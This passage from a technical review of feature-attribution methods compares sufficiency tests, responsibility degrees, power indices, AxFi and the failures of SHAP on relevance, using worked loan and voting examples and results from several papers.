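The table includes the first stage alone for comparison. The X-ray column shows how often the part that best predicted a medical finding overlapped the area radiologists marked. The other columns show how well the discovered parts agree with human labels, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the score expected by chance.

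| Model | Chest X-rays | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.58 | 50 | 49 |
| Soft masks | 0.28 | 42 | 69 |
| Hard masks | 0.56 | 71 | 80 |
| Straight-through | 0.76 | 74 | 98 |

Aniraj and colleagues take the low X-ray score for soft masks as proof that even slight leakage ruins the explanation, but the results are only consistent with that claim. Any overlap counts as a success, which favors larger parts, and straight-through training produced the largest ones. Hard masks also block leakage completely, but did no better on the X-rays than the first stage alone. On a different measure, which compares how well the right part and the wrong parts predict a facial attribute, soft masks did as well as straight-through training.

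The same study shows that a hard mask can leak information if it is applied too late. Many models process the whole image first and then select the patches that belong to the beak, but by then those patches also carry information about the wings. With one widely used network, the correct part of a face predicted its attributes only slightly better than the wrong parts did, by 0.036 in average precision. When the masks separated the parts from the start, the gap was 0.266.

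### Networks that explain themselves

Partial scores can also serve as a step towards sufficient sets. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a network to return a score between 0 and 1 for each feature along with its prediction. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network runs a second time with only those features kept, and the training objective has three parts:

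prediction error + λ × (error of the second run in matching the first) + ξ × (sum of the scores)

The weight ξ plays the same role as the size penalty in a rate-distortion explanation. When Bassan and colleagues lowered it towards zero, the sets grew to half of all the pixels. They think this was because the scores barely moved from their random starting values, about half of which were above the cut-off of 0.5. If so, a score above 0.5 gives no information about the pixel.

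On handwritten digits, the sets contained 1.4% of the pixels on average, or about 11 of 784. For 99.3% of the sets, the prediction stayed the same when an attack algorithm altered the other pixels within a limited range. The network was slightly more accurate than an ordinary one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the sets contained 0.5% of the pixels, but only 81% of the sets passed the test, and accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. Passing means the attack found no counterexample, which is weaker than a proof that none exists.

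The size of the sets depended heavily on what replaced the other pixels. For the digits, the sets contained 0.65% of the pixels, or about five, with random values and 24% with zeros. Five pixels seem very few to recognise a digit by. The parts of the network that explain and predict are trained together, so they could have learned a code in which certain pixels stand for certain digits. The five pixels would then still be enough to produce the prediction in this network, but they would not show what it relied on when given the whole image.

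### Testing explanations by erasing words

Partial masks have a further use in checking scores that some other method has produced. For language models, the features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two common tests take the highest-scoring tokens, R, from a text X and compare the model's probability p for its original answer:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(X) − p(R))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(X) − p(X without R))

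Sufficiency is high if the selected tokens alone preserve the answer, and comprehensiveness is high if removing them makes the answer less probable. Unlike a sufficient set, a high sufficiency score doesn't guarantee the answer for other texts, because the test tries only one replacement for the remaining tokens. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) also adjusts both scores for the model's output on an empty input. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.8 for the selected tokens, 0.7 for the rest and 0.5 for the empty input. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.9 for the selected tokens and 1 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6 for the empty input, so the adjusted score is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, or 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5 after adjustment.

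These tests use hard erasure, which removes or keeps whole tokens. If two methods select the same tokens, they get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the weight to a single token and the other spreads it evenly. Zhao and Aletras propose a soft version that uses every score. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. For soft sufficiency, each number is kept with a probability equal to the token's score, so a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80 of every 100 numbers. For soft comprehensiveness, the same token keeps about 20. The analyst no longer has to decide how many tokens to select, but the scores now have to be usable as probabilities, so rescaling them can change the result even if their order stays the same.

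Zhao and Aletras compared the tests by checking how often each one rated an explanation from a real attribution method above random scores for the same text. They used five methods and four language tasks. Soft comprehensiveness rated the real explanation higher 52.9% of the time, against 39.4% for the hard version. For sufficiency, the rates were 46.2% for the soft version and 34.9% for the hard one. The soft tests did better with all five methods and on most tasks, except for soft sufficiency on news topics and soft comprehensiveness on reading comprehension.

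This is a clear improvement on a low base, since only soft comprehensiveness beat the 50% that a coin flip would give. Ties count as failures here, which lowers all the figures. The comparison also depends on real attribution methods being better than random scores, so a low figure may be due to the methods and not the test. The choice of test affects which method looks best. Of the five methods, DeepLIFT beat random scores most often under soft comprehensiveness and nearly the least often under the hard version.

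Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) later used the soft tests in *Noiser* to compare ten attribution methods on six language models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They added the two soft scores, divided the sum by the result for random scores, and reported the logarithm, so 0 means no better than random. On a task about completing factual statements, two methods based on the models' attention weights averaged slightly below 0. Their own method, Noiser, averaged 1.81, and the next best averaged 0.59. Noiser scores a token by adding a little noise to the numbers that represent it and measuring how much the answer's probability falls. The soft tests also partly damage those numbers, so Noiser's lead may be partly due to its similarity to the tests.

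### Explanations as fuzzy sets

An element can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, and a statement in fuzzy logic can be partly true. In *Complexity of Abduction in Łukasiewicz Logic*, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2025) trace explanations in the form of fuzzy sets back to work from 1995. Such an explanation assigns a degree of truth to each hypothesis. In their example, a lift shows a green light when it carries at least a quarter of its maximum load and a blue light when it carries at most two thirds. If both lights are on, "the lift is loaded" could be true to any degree from 1/4 to 2/3, such as 0.3 or 0.5, so there are infinitely many explanations. Inoue and Kozhemiachenko prefer to state the range itself.

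The degree in such an explanation measures how full the lift is, not how much the load mattered to the lights. A load of 0.3 explains the lights as completely as a load of 0.6. The load is still either part of the explanation or not, and Inoue and Kozhemiachenko define relevant and necessary hypotheses for fuzzy logic too.

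## How can yes-or-no reasons be turned into degrees?

A feature can have a degree of importance even if every explanation either contains it or leaves it out. One way to measure this is to count the explanations that contain the feature. Another is to measure how much else would have to change before the feature made a difference.

### Degree of responsibility

Suppose a candidate wins an election with 11 voters. If the vote was 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone. If it was 11–0, none of them could, although the candidate plainly won because of their votes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count a vote as a cause if the result would depend on it after some other votes had changed. They score the vote by how many changes that takes:

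degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other votes that must change before changing this vote alone would alter the result. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each vote for the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other votes must switch before one more switch changes the result, so each vote's degree is 1/6. A vote for the loser has a degree of 0.

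The majority model with eleven yes-or-no features works the same way. As the majority shrinks, each yes vote's degree of responsibility rises, from 1/6 with eleven yes votes to 1/2 with seven and 1 with six. These degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 11/6 when all eleven features vote yes and to 6 when six do.

To score a feature of a classifier:

1. Change some of the other features in a way that leaves the prediction as it was.
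2. Change the feature in question as well.
3. If the prediction now changes, the features from step 1 form a contingency set.
4. Let k be the size of the smallest contingency set. If there is none, the score is 0.

Applicant A would lose the loan if only the income were removed, so income scores 1. Removing the credit history changes the decision only if the guarantor is also removed, so each scores 1/2. The postcode scores 0.

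*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) defines the score for classifiers through contrastive sets. A feature's score is 1/|Y|, where Y is the smallest contrastive set that contains it. For applicant A, the sets {x1} and {x2, x3} give the same three scores as before.

The two definitions can differ when one change undoes another. Suppose that changing feature a reverses a decision, changing a and c restores it, and changing a, b and c reverses it again. Suppose also that b makes no difference unless both a and c have changed. Then b has a contingency set of size two and a degree of responsibility of 1/3. But b is in no contrastive set, because changing a alone is enough to reverse the decision, so Bertossi's definition gives b a degree of 0.

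*Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that classifies days by whether the weather suits tennis. Its output is yes for a rainy, hot day with normal humidity and a weak wind. Changing the humidity to high is enough to reverse this output, so humidity scores 1. Changing the outlook to sunny reverses it only if the wind also becomes strong, so the outlook and the wind score 1/2 each.

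Bertossi and Reyes consider this score best suited to features with two values. Suppose income came in ten bands. It would score 1 whether only one or all of the other nine bands would reverse an approval. For features with many values, they recommend a generalised score that averages the effect over the possible changes.

### Which changes count, and who knows what

A degree of responsibility depends on which changes the analyst allows. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. If the analyst may suppose that Billy's rock misses, the result depends on Suzy's throw without any further change, and Suzy's degree is 1. If Billy never misses, the analyst must first suppose that he does not throw, which lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. Someone explaining a classifier must likewise choose whether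 to allow a contingency set that describes an applicant who could not exist.

A number below 1 can also reflect uncertainty. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations a person considers possible. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person holding that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An adviser may know that a loan applicant has an income and a good credit history, but not whether there is a guarantor. The credit history's degree of responsibility for the approval is 1 without a guarantor and 1/2 with one, so if the adviser considers both cases equally likely, its degree of blame is 3/4.

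The exact degree can be hard to compute. A program can find k by binary search, checking a few times whether there is a contingency set of at most a given size. But Chockler and Halpern show that each check can be as hard as any problem in NP when variables have two values, and as hard as any in Σ₂ᴾ when they have more. Bertossi proves that for some classifiers that run in polynomial time, deciding whether a score exceeds a threshold is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP.

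### Responsibility maps for images

An image has too many pixels to calculate each one's responsibility exactly, so Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, approximate it with a tool called ReX. Each pixel either keeps its original value or takes a fixed masking value, and the outcome is whether the network still gives the same classification. ReX produces a map of the pixels' responsibility and a small set of pixels that is enough for the classification when the rest are masked. On average, these sets covered 3 to 5% of an image, less than the sets from the other tools that need no access to the network's internals.

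The scores on such a map depend on how much of the image is redundant. If a classification stays the same when any 999 pixels are masked, no pixel can have a degree of responsibility above 1/1,000, however clearly the picture shows its subject. Comparing pixels within one image therefore makes more sense than comparing scores between images.

The method also assumes that masking one pixel leaves the others unchanged. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption for photographs, where an object in front of the subject hides part of it without altering the rest. They warn that the assumption may fail for networks that first translate the image into concepts.

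### Counting sufficient reasons

Degrees of responsibility describe how a prediction could change, while other scores describe what guarantees it. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an approved loan with three sufficient reasons: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. An applicant who is told only {age, purpose} cannot tell that the credit score alone would have been enough.

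Giving the applicant every reason works here, but some models have too many reasons to list. In *ASTERYX*, Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2021) explained networks that recognise handwritten digits by training a random forest to imitate each network near a given image. For the network that recognises fives, the forests had an average of 99,174 contrastive sets per image, and the number of sufficient reasons was of the same order of magnitude.

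Biradar and colleagues propose three ways to condense the reasons into one score per feature:

- The Holler-Packel index is the number of sufficient reasons that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index adds up 1/|S| over every sufficient reason S that contains the feature. Each reason thus divides one point equally among its members.
- The responsibility index is 1/|S| for the smallest sufficient reason S that contains the feature.

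The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices come from the study of voting power. Formal feature attribution divides the Holler-Packel index by the number of reasons, which gives the share of reasons that contain the feature. Its weighted version divides the Deegan-Packel index by the same number.

The table compares the indices with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for the loan with three reasons:

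| Score | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The credit score alone is enough to get the loan and age alone is not, yet the Holler-Packel index gives them the same value because each is in one reason. The degree of responsibility also gives them the same value, because losing the loan takes three changes: the credit score, the bank balance, and either age or purpose. The responsibility index is therefore a different quantity from the degree of responsibility, despite its name. The two also differ for applicant A's income, where the index is 1/2 and the degree is 1.

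Another example from Biradar and colleagues shows a further difference between the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices. A refusal has the sufficient reasons {age, credit}, {age, bank balance} and {bank balance, credit, purpose}. Age, credit and bank balance each appear in two reasons, so they tie on the Holler-Packel index. They also tie on the responsibility index, at 1/2. The Deegan-Packel index gives age 1 and the other two 5/6, because age is not in the largest reason. Biradar and colleagues do not argue for one index over another.

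Boumazouza and colleagues had already scored a feature by the share of reasons that contain it and, separately, by the inverse of those reasons' average size. Oddly, the second score can fall when a feature gains a reason. If a feature's only sufficient reason has two features, it scores 1/2, but if it is also in a reason with four features, the average size is 3 and the score falls to 1/3. The responsibility index avoids this by using only the smallest reason that contains the feature.

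### What the axioms establish

Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one to satisfy a certain list of conditions. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices share three:

- Symmetry: the order in which someone lists the features makes no difference.
- Null feature: a feature in no sufficient reason gets 0.
- Minimal monotonicity: a feature's score cannot fall from one prediction to another if it keeps all its sufficient reasons, and it stays the same if those reasons are exactly the same.

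The fourth condition fixes the sum of the scores. This sum must equal the number of sufficient reasons for the Deegan-Packel index, and the combined size of all those reasons for the Holler-Packel index.

Applicant A shows how the conditions determine the scores. If a prediction's only sufficient reason is {x1, x2}, the total is 1 and symmetry gives each feature 1/2. Applicant A's credit history is in only that same reason, so monotonicity gives it 1/2 too. The same argument gives the guarantor 1/2. Since A's approval has two reasons, the total must be 2, which leaves 1 for income. If the total is instead the combined size of the reasons, which is 4, the same steps give income 2 and the other two features 1 each, which is the Holler-Packel index.

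The choice of index therefore depends largely on what the scores are required to add up to. Requiring them to add up to the number of reasons is plausible if each reason should count equally. The total required for the Holler-Packel index is just the sum of the Holler-Packel scores, so the index's theorem gives it little independent support.

The responsibility index keeps symmetry and the null-feature condition, but its version of monotonicity rewards a feature for being in a smaller reason. A feature whose only sufficient reason is itself must score 1. If someone merges several relevant features into one, the merged feature cannot score more than their combined score, and it must equal that score if those features form the smallest reason containing each of them.

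Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score can satisfy the three shared conditions and always add up to 1. Suppose the only reason for one prediction is {1, 2}, so features 1 and 2 get 1/2 each. If another prediction has both {1, 2} and {3, 4} as reasons, monotonicity keeps features 1 and 2 at 1/2. The same argument gives 1/2 each to features 3 and 4, so the total is 2.

Weighted formal feature attribution adds up to 1, so it has to break one of the conditions. In this example, the scores of features 1 and 2 fall from 1/2 to 1/4 when {3, 4} becomes a reason, even though their own reason has not changed. Dividing by the number of reasons does not affect the order of the features within one prediction, but a feature may score lower in another prediction only because that prediction has more reasons that do not involve the feature.

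### A test with a hidden bias

Biradar and colleagues tested whether the indices could expose models built to deceive LIME and SHAP. These models use a sensitive feature to make decisions on realistic inputs, but use unrelated features on artificial ones. LIME and SHAP query the model on many artificial inputs, so they can miss the bias.

Race was the sensitive feature in a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants. When the model used two unrelated features on artificial inputs, LIME never ranked race first, and SHAP ranked it first for 41.6% of people. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices ranked race first for about 85% of people in the LIME test and 87% in the SHAP test.

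The responsibility index did so for 92 and 95%, but it often declared ties. It also put each of the two unrelated features first for about 60% of people, versus about 15% for the other indices, so its higher figures do not make it better at singling out race. The experiment required a complete list of sufficient reasons for each person, which an auditor could not obtain for a large network.

### The chance of being critical

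In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare a set of fixed features to a coalition of voters, and a sufficient set to a winning coalition. A feature is critical to a sufficient set if the set would not be sufficient without it. Létoffé and colleagues argue that a feature's importance should depend on its chance of being critical, which is how Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power in 1954. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel power indices consider only minimal sufficient sets.

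The value function is now

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

The Shapley value of a feature is then the share of orderings in which its arrival makes the set sufficient. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, ignores the order and gives every set of the other features the same weight:

Bᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

For applicant A, the postcode never makes a set sufficient, so it can be left out. Income completes a sufficient set unless it is added first, because otherwise the credit history or the guarantor is already in the set. Income comes first in a third of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 2/3. In those orderings, whichever of the other two is added next completes the set, so the credit history and the guarantor get 1/6 each.

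The Banzhaf index uses the four possible sets of the other two features. Adding income makes three of them sufficient, all except the empty set, so income scores 3/4. Adding credit history makes a set sufficient only when the set contains income but not the guarantor, so credit history scores 1/4.

The Shapley values equal those from the earlier calculation with an all-zero baseline because the lender's rule is monotonic. Under such a rule, a set of features guarantees A's approval exactly when A is still approved with every other feature set to 0. The two calculations can differ for a model that is not monotonic.

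SHAP applies the same averaging to the share of applicants who get the loan, so it gives income 3/8 when income is added first. If the value is sufficiency instead, income gets 0 in that case, because income alone does not guarantee the loan.

### Comparing insufficient sets

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, object that a value function based on sufficiency treats all insufficient sets alike. For applicant A, fixing only the income and fixing only the postcode both have a value of 0. But fixing the income rules out applicant B as a counterexample, while fixing the postcode rules out neither B nor an applicant who has only an income. Huang and colleagues think the score should reflect whether one insufficient set excludes more counterexamples than another.

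Their score, AxFi, is short for "adversarial examples-based feature importance". An adversarial example is an input close to the instance that gets a different prediction. AxFi counts only those that change exactly the features in some contrastive set. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the contrastive sets Y₁, …, Yₙ.
2. For each set Yᵢ, count the counterexamples that change exactly its features. Call this number wᵢ.
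3. Give a set S of fixed features the value v(S) = (1/n) × (the sum of wᵢ over every Yᵢ that shares a feature with S).
4. Calculate Shapley values or Banzhaf indices from v.

Fixing a feature shared with a contrastive set rules out all the counterexamples for that set. Fixing a set of features that shares at least one with every contrastive set therefore rules out all counterexamples, so the set is sufficient.

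The last step has a shortcut. A contrastive set with |Y| features adds w/n to the value when the first of its features arrives. Each is equally likely to be first, so they share the amount equally:

AxFi (Shapley version) of feature j = (1/n) × Σ over Yᵢ containing j of wᵢ/|Yᵢ|

The Banzhaf version divides by 2^(|Yᵢ| − 1) instead, because j adds something only if none of the set's other features is already fixed. The two versions agree when no contrastive set has more than two features.

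Applicant A has two contrastive sets, {x1} and {x2, x3}, with one counterexample each. Income scores 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and the credit history and the guarantor score 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 each. Applicants who lack the income and something else do not count as counterexamples, because losing the income alone would have been enough to change the decision.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, counting counterexamples distinguishes features that tie under every score based on sufficient reasons. Any two of the model's three features form a sufficient reason. The same pairs are also the contrastive sets, with one counterexample for {1, 2}, four for {1, 3} and two for {2, 3}. AxFi gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Feature 3 ranks highest because its pairs exclude the most counterexamples.

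### How the counts can mislead

The counts depend on how many values each feature has. Suppose the lender records credit history in six grades and accepts only the best. Applicant A's sufficient reasons remain the same, but {x2, x3} now has five counterexamples, one for each lower grade. AxFi becomes 1/2 for income and 5/4 for both credit history and the guarantor. Income has the lowest score even though it is in every sufficient reason and losing it alone would make the lender refuse A. Huang and colleagues use the same numbers to prove that AxFi can rank one feature below a second even when every sufficient reason that contains the second also contains the first.

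Their software replaces the counts with the fraction of sampled inputs that are counterexamples when the features in the contrastive set vary. With two grades, the fractions are 1/2 for {x1} and 1/4 for {x2, x3} if every combination of values is equally likely. Applicant A's scores become 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, so income scores four times as high as the credit history instead of twice. With six grades, the fraction for {x2, x3} is 5/12 and income still scores highest. The choice between counts and fractions can therefore change the order of the features.

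AxFi's scores agree with the labels in one way, since a feature scores above 0 exactly when it is relevant. In the Shapley version, the scores also add up to the value of the full set of features. The definition assumes the features are independent.

Computation time depends on the kind of model. Huang and colleagues show that AxFi takes polynomial time to compute for decision trees, while the responsibility index is NP-hard even for them. They also construct a family of trees with 3k features, 2k contrastive sets and 2^k sufficient reasons. A tree in this family with 60 features has 40 contrastive sets and over a million sufficient reasons, which gives a score based on contrastive sets a large computational advantage.

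In experiments, AxFi took less than a third as long as weighted formal feature attribution on three classification trees. On two logistic regression models, it took five to six times as long because counterexamples are harder to count for these models. On one set of boosted trees, both methods took several hundred thousand times as long as SHAP.

### Applicant A on every score

The table collects the scores for applicant A's approval. The postcode gets 0 from all of them.

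| Score | Income (x1) | Credit history (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | x1 divided by x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility index (smallest reason) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Formal feature attribution (share of reasons) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Deegan-Packel index, divided by the number of reasons | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| AxFi, with counts | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
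| Banzhaf index on sufficiency | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Shapley value on sufficiency | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4 |
| SHAP | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5.5 |

No score ranks credit history above income, but the ratio of income's score to credit history's ranges from 1 to 5.5. All eight rows correctly describe the same applicant and the same rule. "Income mattered four times as much as credit history" is therefore incomplete without the name of the score. A precise version would be that income is four times as likely as credit history to complete a sufficient set when features are added in random order.

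Equal scores can also mean different things. Credit history scores 1/2 in each of the first three rows. In the first row, this means that the smallest sufficient reason containing credit history has two features. In the second, it means that one other change would make the approval depend on credit history. In the third, it means that credit history is in half of the sufficient reasons.

The ratios also follow no fixed pattern across models. In the points system, where income earns 3 points and four other features earn 1 each, SHAP and the Shapley value on sufficiency both make income six times as important as the guarantor, and the Banzhaf index makes it seven times as important. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for both features, since either one becomes decisive after a single other change. Like the yes-or-no labels, it does not reflect the difference in their weights.

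On real data, the scores often rank features differently too. Huang and colleagues compared the top five features under different scores, using a measure of overlap that is 0.97 for identical lists. The average overlap between AxFi and weighted formal feature attribution ranged from 0.08 on wine data to 0.79 on data about software changes. Ties may explain part of the difference, since tied features still have to be listed in some order. Switching between the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi mattered much less, with an average overlap of at least 0.95 on nine of the ten datasets.

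Even where the scores agree, they do not show which features work together. If a prediction's sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, all four features get equal values on every score based on sufficient reasons. The same is true if the reasons are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Checking whether features 1 and 2 are enough together requires the reasons themselves.

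## Can a yes-or-no claim be read off an additive score?

Additive scores such as SHAP values divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. People often draw yes-or-no conclusions from them, taking a score of 0 to mean a feature did not matter and a large score to mean it did. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) mention cancer researchers who wanted to know whether dropping certain eligibility criteria from clinical trials would change the measured effect on survival. The cancer researchers concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect.

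A yes-or-no claim based on SHAP values can be wrong, because the values can conflict with a feature's logical relevance and can fail to show what a small change in the feature would do.

### Applicant B's scores

Applicant B has everything except a stable income, and the lender refuses the loan. For B, v(S) is the share of approvals among applicants who match B on the features in S. This share is 3/8 when nothing is known and 0 whenever the income is known. It is 1/2 when the credit history, the guarantor or both are known but the income is not. The postcode again adds nothing, so six orders are enough:

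| Order of arrival | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | −1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | −1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x3, x2, x1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average** | **−11/24** | **1/24** | **1/24** |

The scores add up to −3/8, as efficiency requires. The only sufficient reason for B's refusal is {x1}, so the credit history and the guarantor are irrelevant to the refusal, yet both have scores above 0.

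Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to results like this one. They expect irrelevant features to have scores of 0 and relevant features to have nonzero scores, and they show that SHAP values can violate both expectations.

A follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), gives a recipe for constructing such cases with any number of features, as long as there are three or more. The recipe combines a strict rule with a more lenient one and adds a feature that determines which rule applies. The lender's rule already has this form. Applicants with a good credit history need only an income, while others need an income and a guarantor. B has a good history, so the lenient rule applies, but B would fail either rule.

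The same thing happens in any monotonic rule with yes-or-no features. A refused applicant's strengths are irrelevant to the refusal, because having them never helps guarantee it. Yet each strength the rule uses gets a score above 0.

### A score of zero for a relevant feature

In B's case the income still has by far the largest score. Other examples are more serious. One from Huang and Marques-Silva can be retold as a loan rule. Suppose a lender checks the credit history of applicants who have a stable income and asks everyone else for a guarantor. An applicant with all three features gets the loan, and the sufficient reasons are {income, history} and {history, guarantor}. Income is therefore relevant. Its SHAP value depends on what is already known when it arrives:

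| Already known | Chance of approval before | Chance after learning the income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| history | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 |
| guarantor | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| history and guarantor | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two changes have equal weight and cancel out, so income scores 0. The credit history scores 3/8 and the guarantor 1/8.

The problem also affects numerical outputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, describe a model with the same structure as this example. A lender charges 10% interest to everyone with a fixed-rate contract. Customers without one pay 12% if they have another loan and 4% if they don't. All four combinations of contract type and other-loan status are equally common, so the average rate is 9%.

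Consider a customer with both a contract and another loan. The contract guarantees a 10% rate, whether or not the customer has the other loan. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the other loan sets the rate and the contract is irrelevant. The contract raises the expected rate from 9% to 10% if it is added first and lowers it from 11% to 10% if it is added second, so its average score is 0. The other loan adds 2 percentage points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its average score is +1 point.

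Létoffé and colleagues constructed versions of this model whose output varies smoothly with the features. In some of them, the output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs, a property called Lipschitz continuity that researchers use to make models more robust. The scores were just as misleading about relevance, so sudden jumps in the output are not the cause.

### The largest score for an irrelevant feature

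Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. In an equivalent form, the model has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when x4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. Changing x1, x2 or x3 alone would change the output to 1, but changing x4 alone would leave it at 0. The only sufficient reason is {x1, x2, x3}, so x4 is irrelevant.

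The SHAP values are 11/64 (0.172) for x4 and −23/192 (−0.120) for each of the others. The score of x4 is the average of its contributions in the four places where it can arrive:

| Other features already known | Expected output before x4 | Expected output after x4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| three | 0 | 0 |

Learning that x4 is 1 doubles the expected output unless all the other features are already known, in which case it makes no difference. The output is 0, and x4's score is positive. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the reading that x4 therefore pushed towards an output of 1, because x4 doesn't help to change the output or to guarantee it.

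### How common the conflicts are

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every function of four yes-or-no features except the two whose output never changes. This gave 65,534 functions with 16 instances each. They compared the sizes of the scores and ignored the signs, except in the third row of the table:

| Conflict | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6 |
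| an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0 |
| an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1 |
| a relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| an irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16 |

The percentages of functions overstate how common the conflicts are, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 instances has a conflict. Most of these functions are also not monotonic and would make strange lending rules.

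Decision trees trained on six public datasets better show what happens in practice, although these datasets also had only six to ten yes-or-no features. Huang and Marques-Silva examined 3,200 instances and found that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 31% of them. The rate ranged from 3% to 59% across datasets. In one instance with nine features, the second- and third-ranked features were both irrelevant. No relevant feature scored 0 in these trees.

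All these results concern exact SHAP values. The popular SHAP software estimates these values, and its estimates put the features in the same order as the exact values for 3.5% of the instances. Even a small error can swap features with nearly equal scores, so this figure does not show how large the errors were.

### Two meanings of influence

Marques-Silva and Huang call the use of Shapley values in explainability "fundamentally flawed". That judgment depends on the assumption that a score should follow logical relevance. A SHAP value instead measures how much learning a feature changes the expected output, on average, as someone learns the applicant's features one by one. Someone who learns only that B has a good credit history should raise the estimated chance of approval from 3/8 to 1/2. The score of 1/24 correctly averages this increase with the cases in which the history doesn't change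 the estimate.

The score also shows that the credit history counted in B's favour, which the sufficient reason omits. B still has reason to maintain a good history, even though it was called "irrelevant", because once B finds a stable job, the loan will depend on having either a good history or a guarantor.

The dispute is partly about what "influence" means. The critics quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The dummy property guarantees a contribution of 0 only for a feature that never changes v(S), whichever other features are already known. B's credit history changes v(S) when the income is unknown, although it has no effect on B's refusal. Anyone who took the 2010 statement to be about B's refusal would expect credit history to score 0.

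This reply works less well for relevant features that score 0. In the rule that switches between the credit history and the guarantor, learning the income can raise or lower the expected output by a quarter. A score of 0 therefore misleads readers who don't know that positive and negative changes can cancel, even about what SHAP is meant to measure.

Some yes-or-no claims follow from SHAP values. With the marginal version of v(S), an exact score other than 0 means that the model uses the feature for some inputs, because an unused feature always gets 0. B's score of 1/24 therefore shows that the lender's rule uses the credit history for some inputs. If a rule is monotonic, its features are yes-or-no, and every combination of values can occur, then a score of 0 also means that the rule never uses the feature, because the feature's contributions all have the same sign and cannot cancel.

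### Changing the value function

The critics now think Shapley values are worth keeping. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) attribute the problem to the value function, because an expected output depends on how the model treats inputs that have little to do with the prediction. In the interest-rate example, the rates of 4% and 12% apply only to customers without a contract. If all those customers paid 12%, the contract's score for the same customer would be −1 point, and if they all paid 8%, it would be +1.

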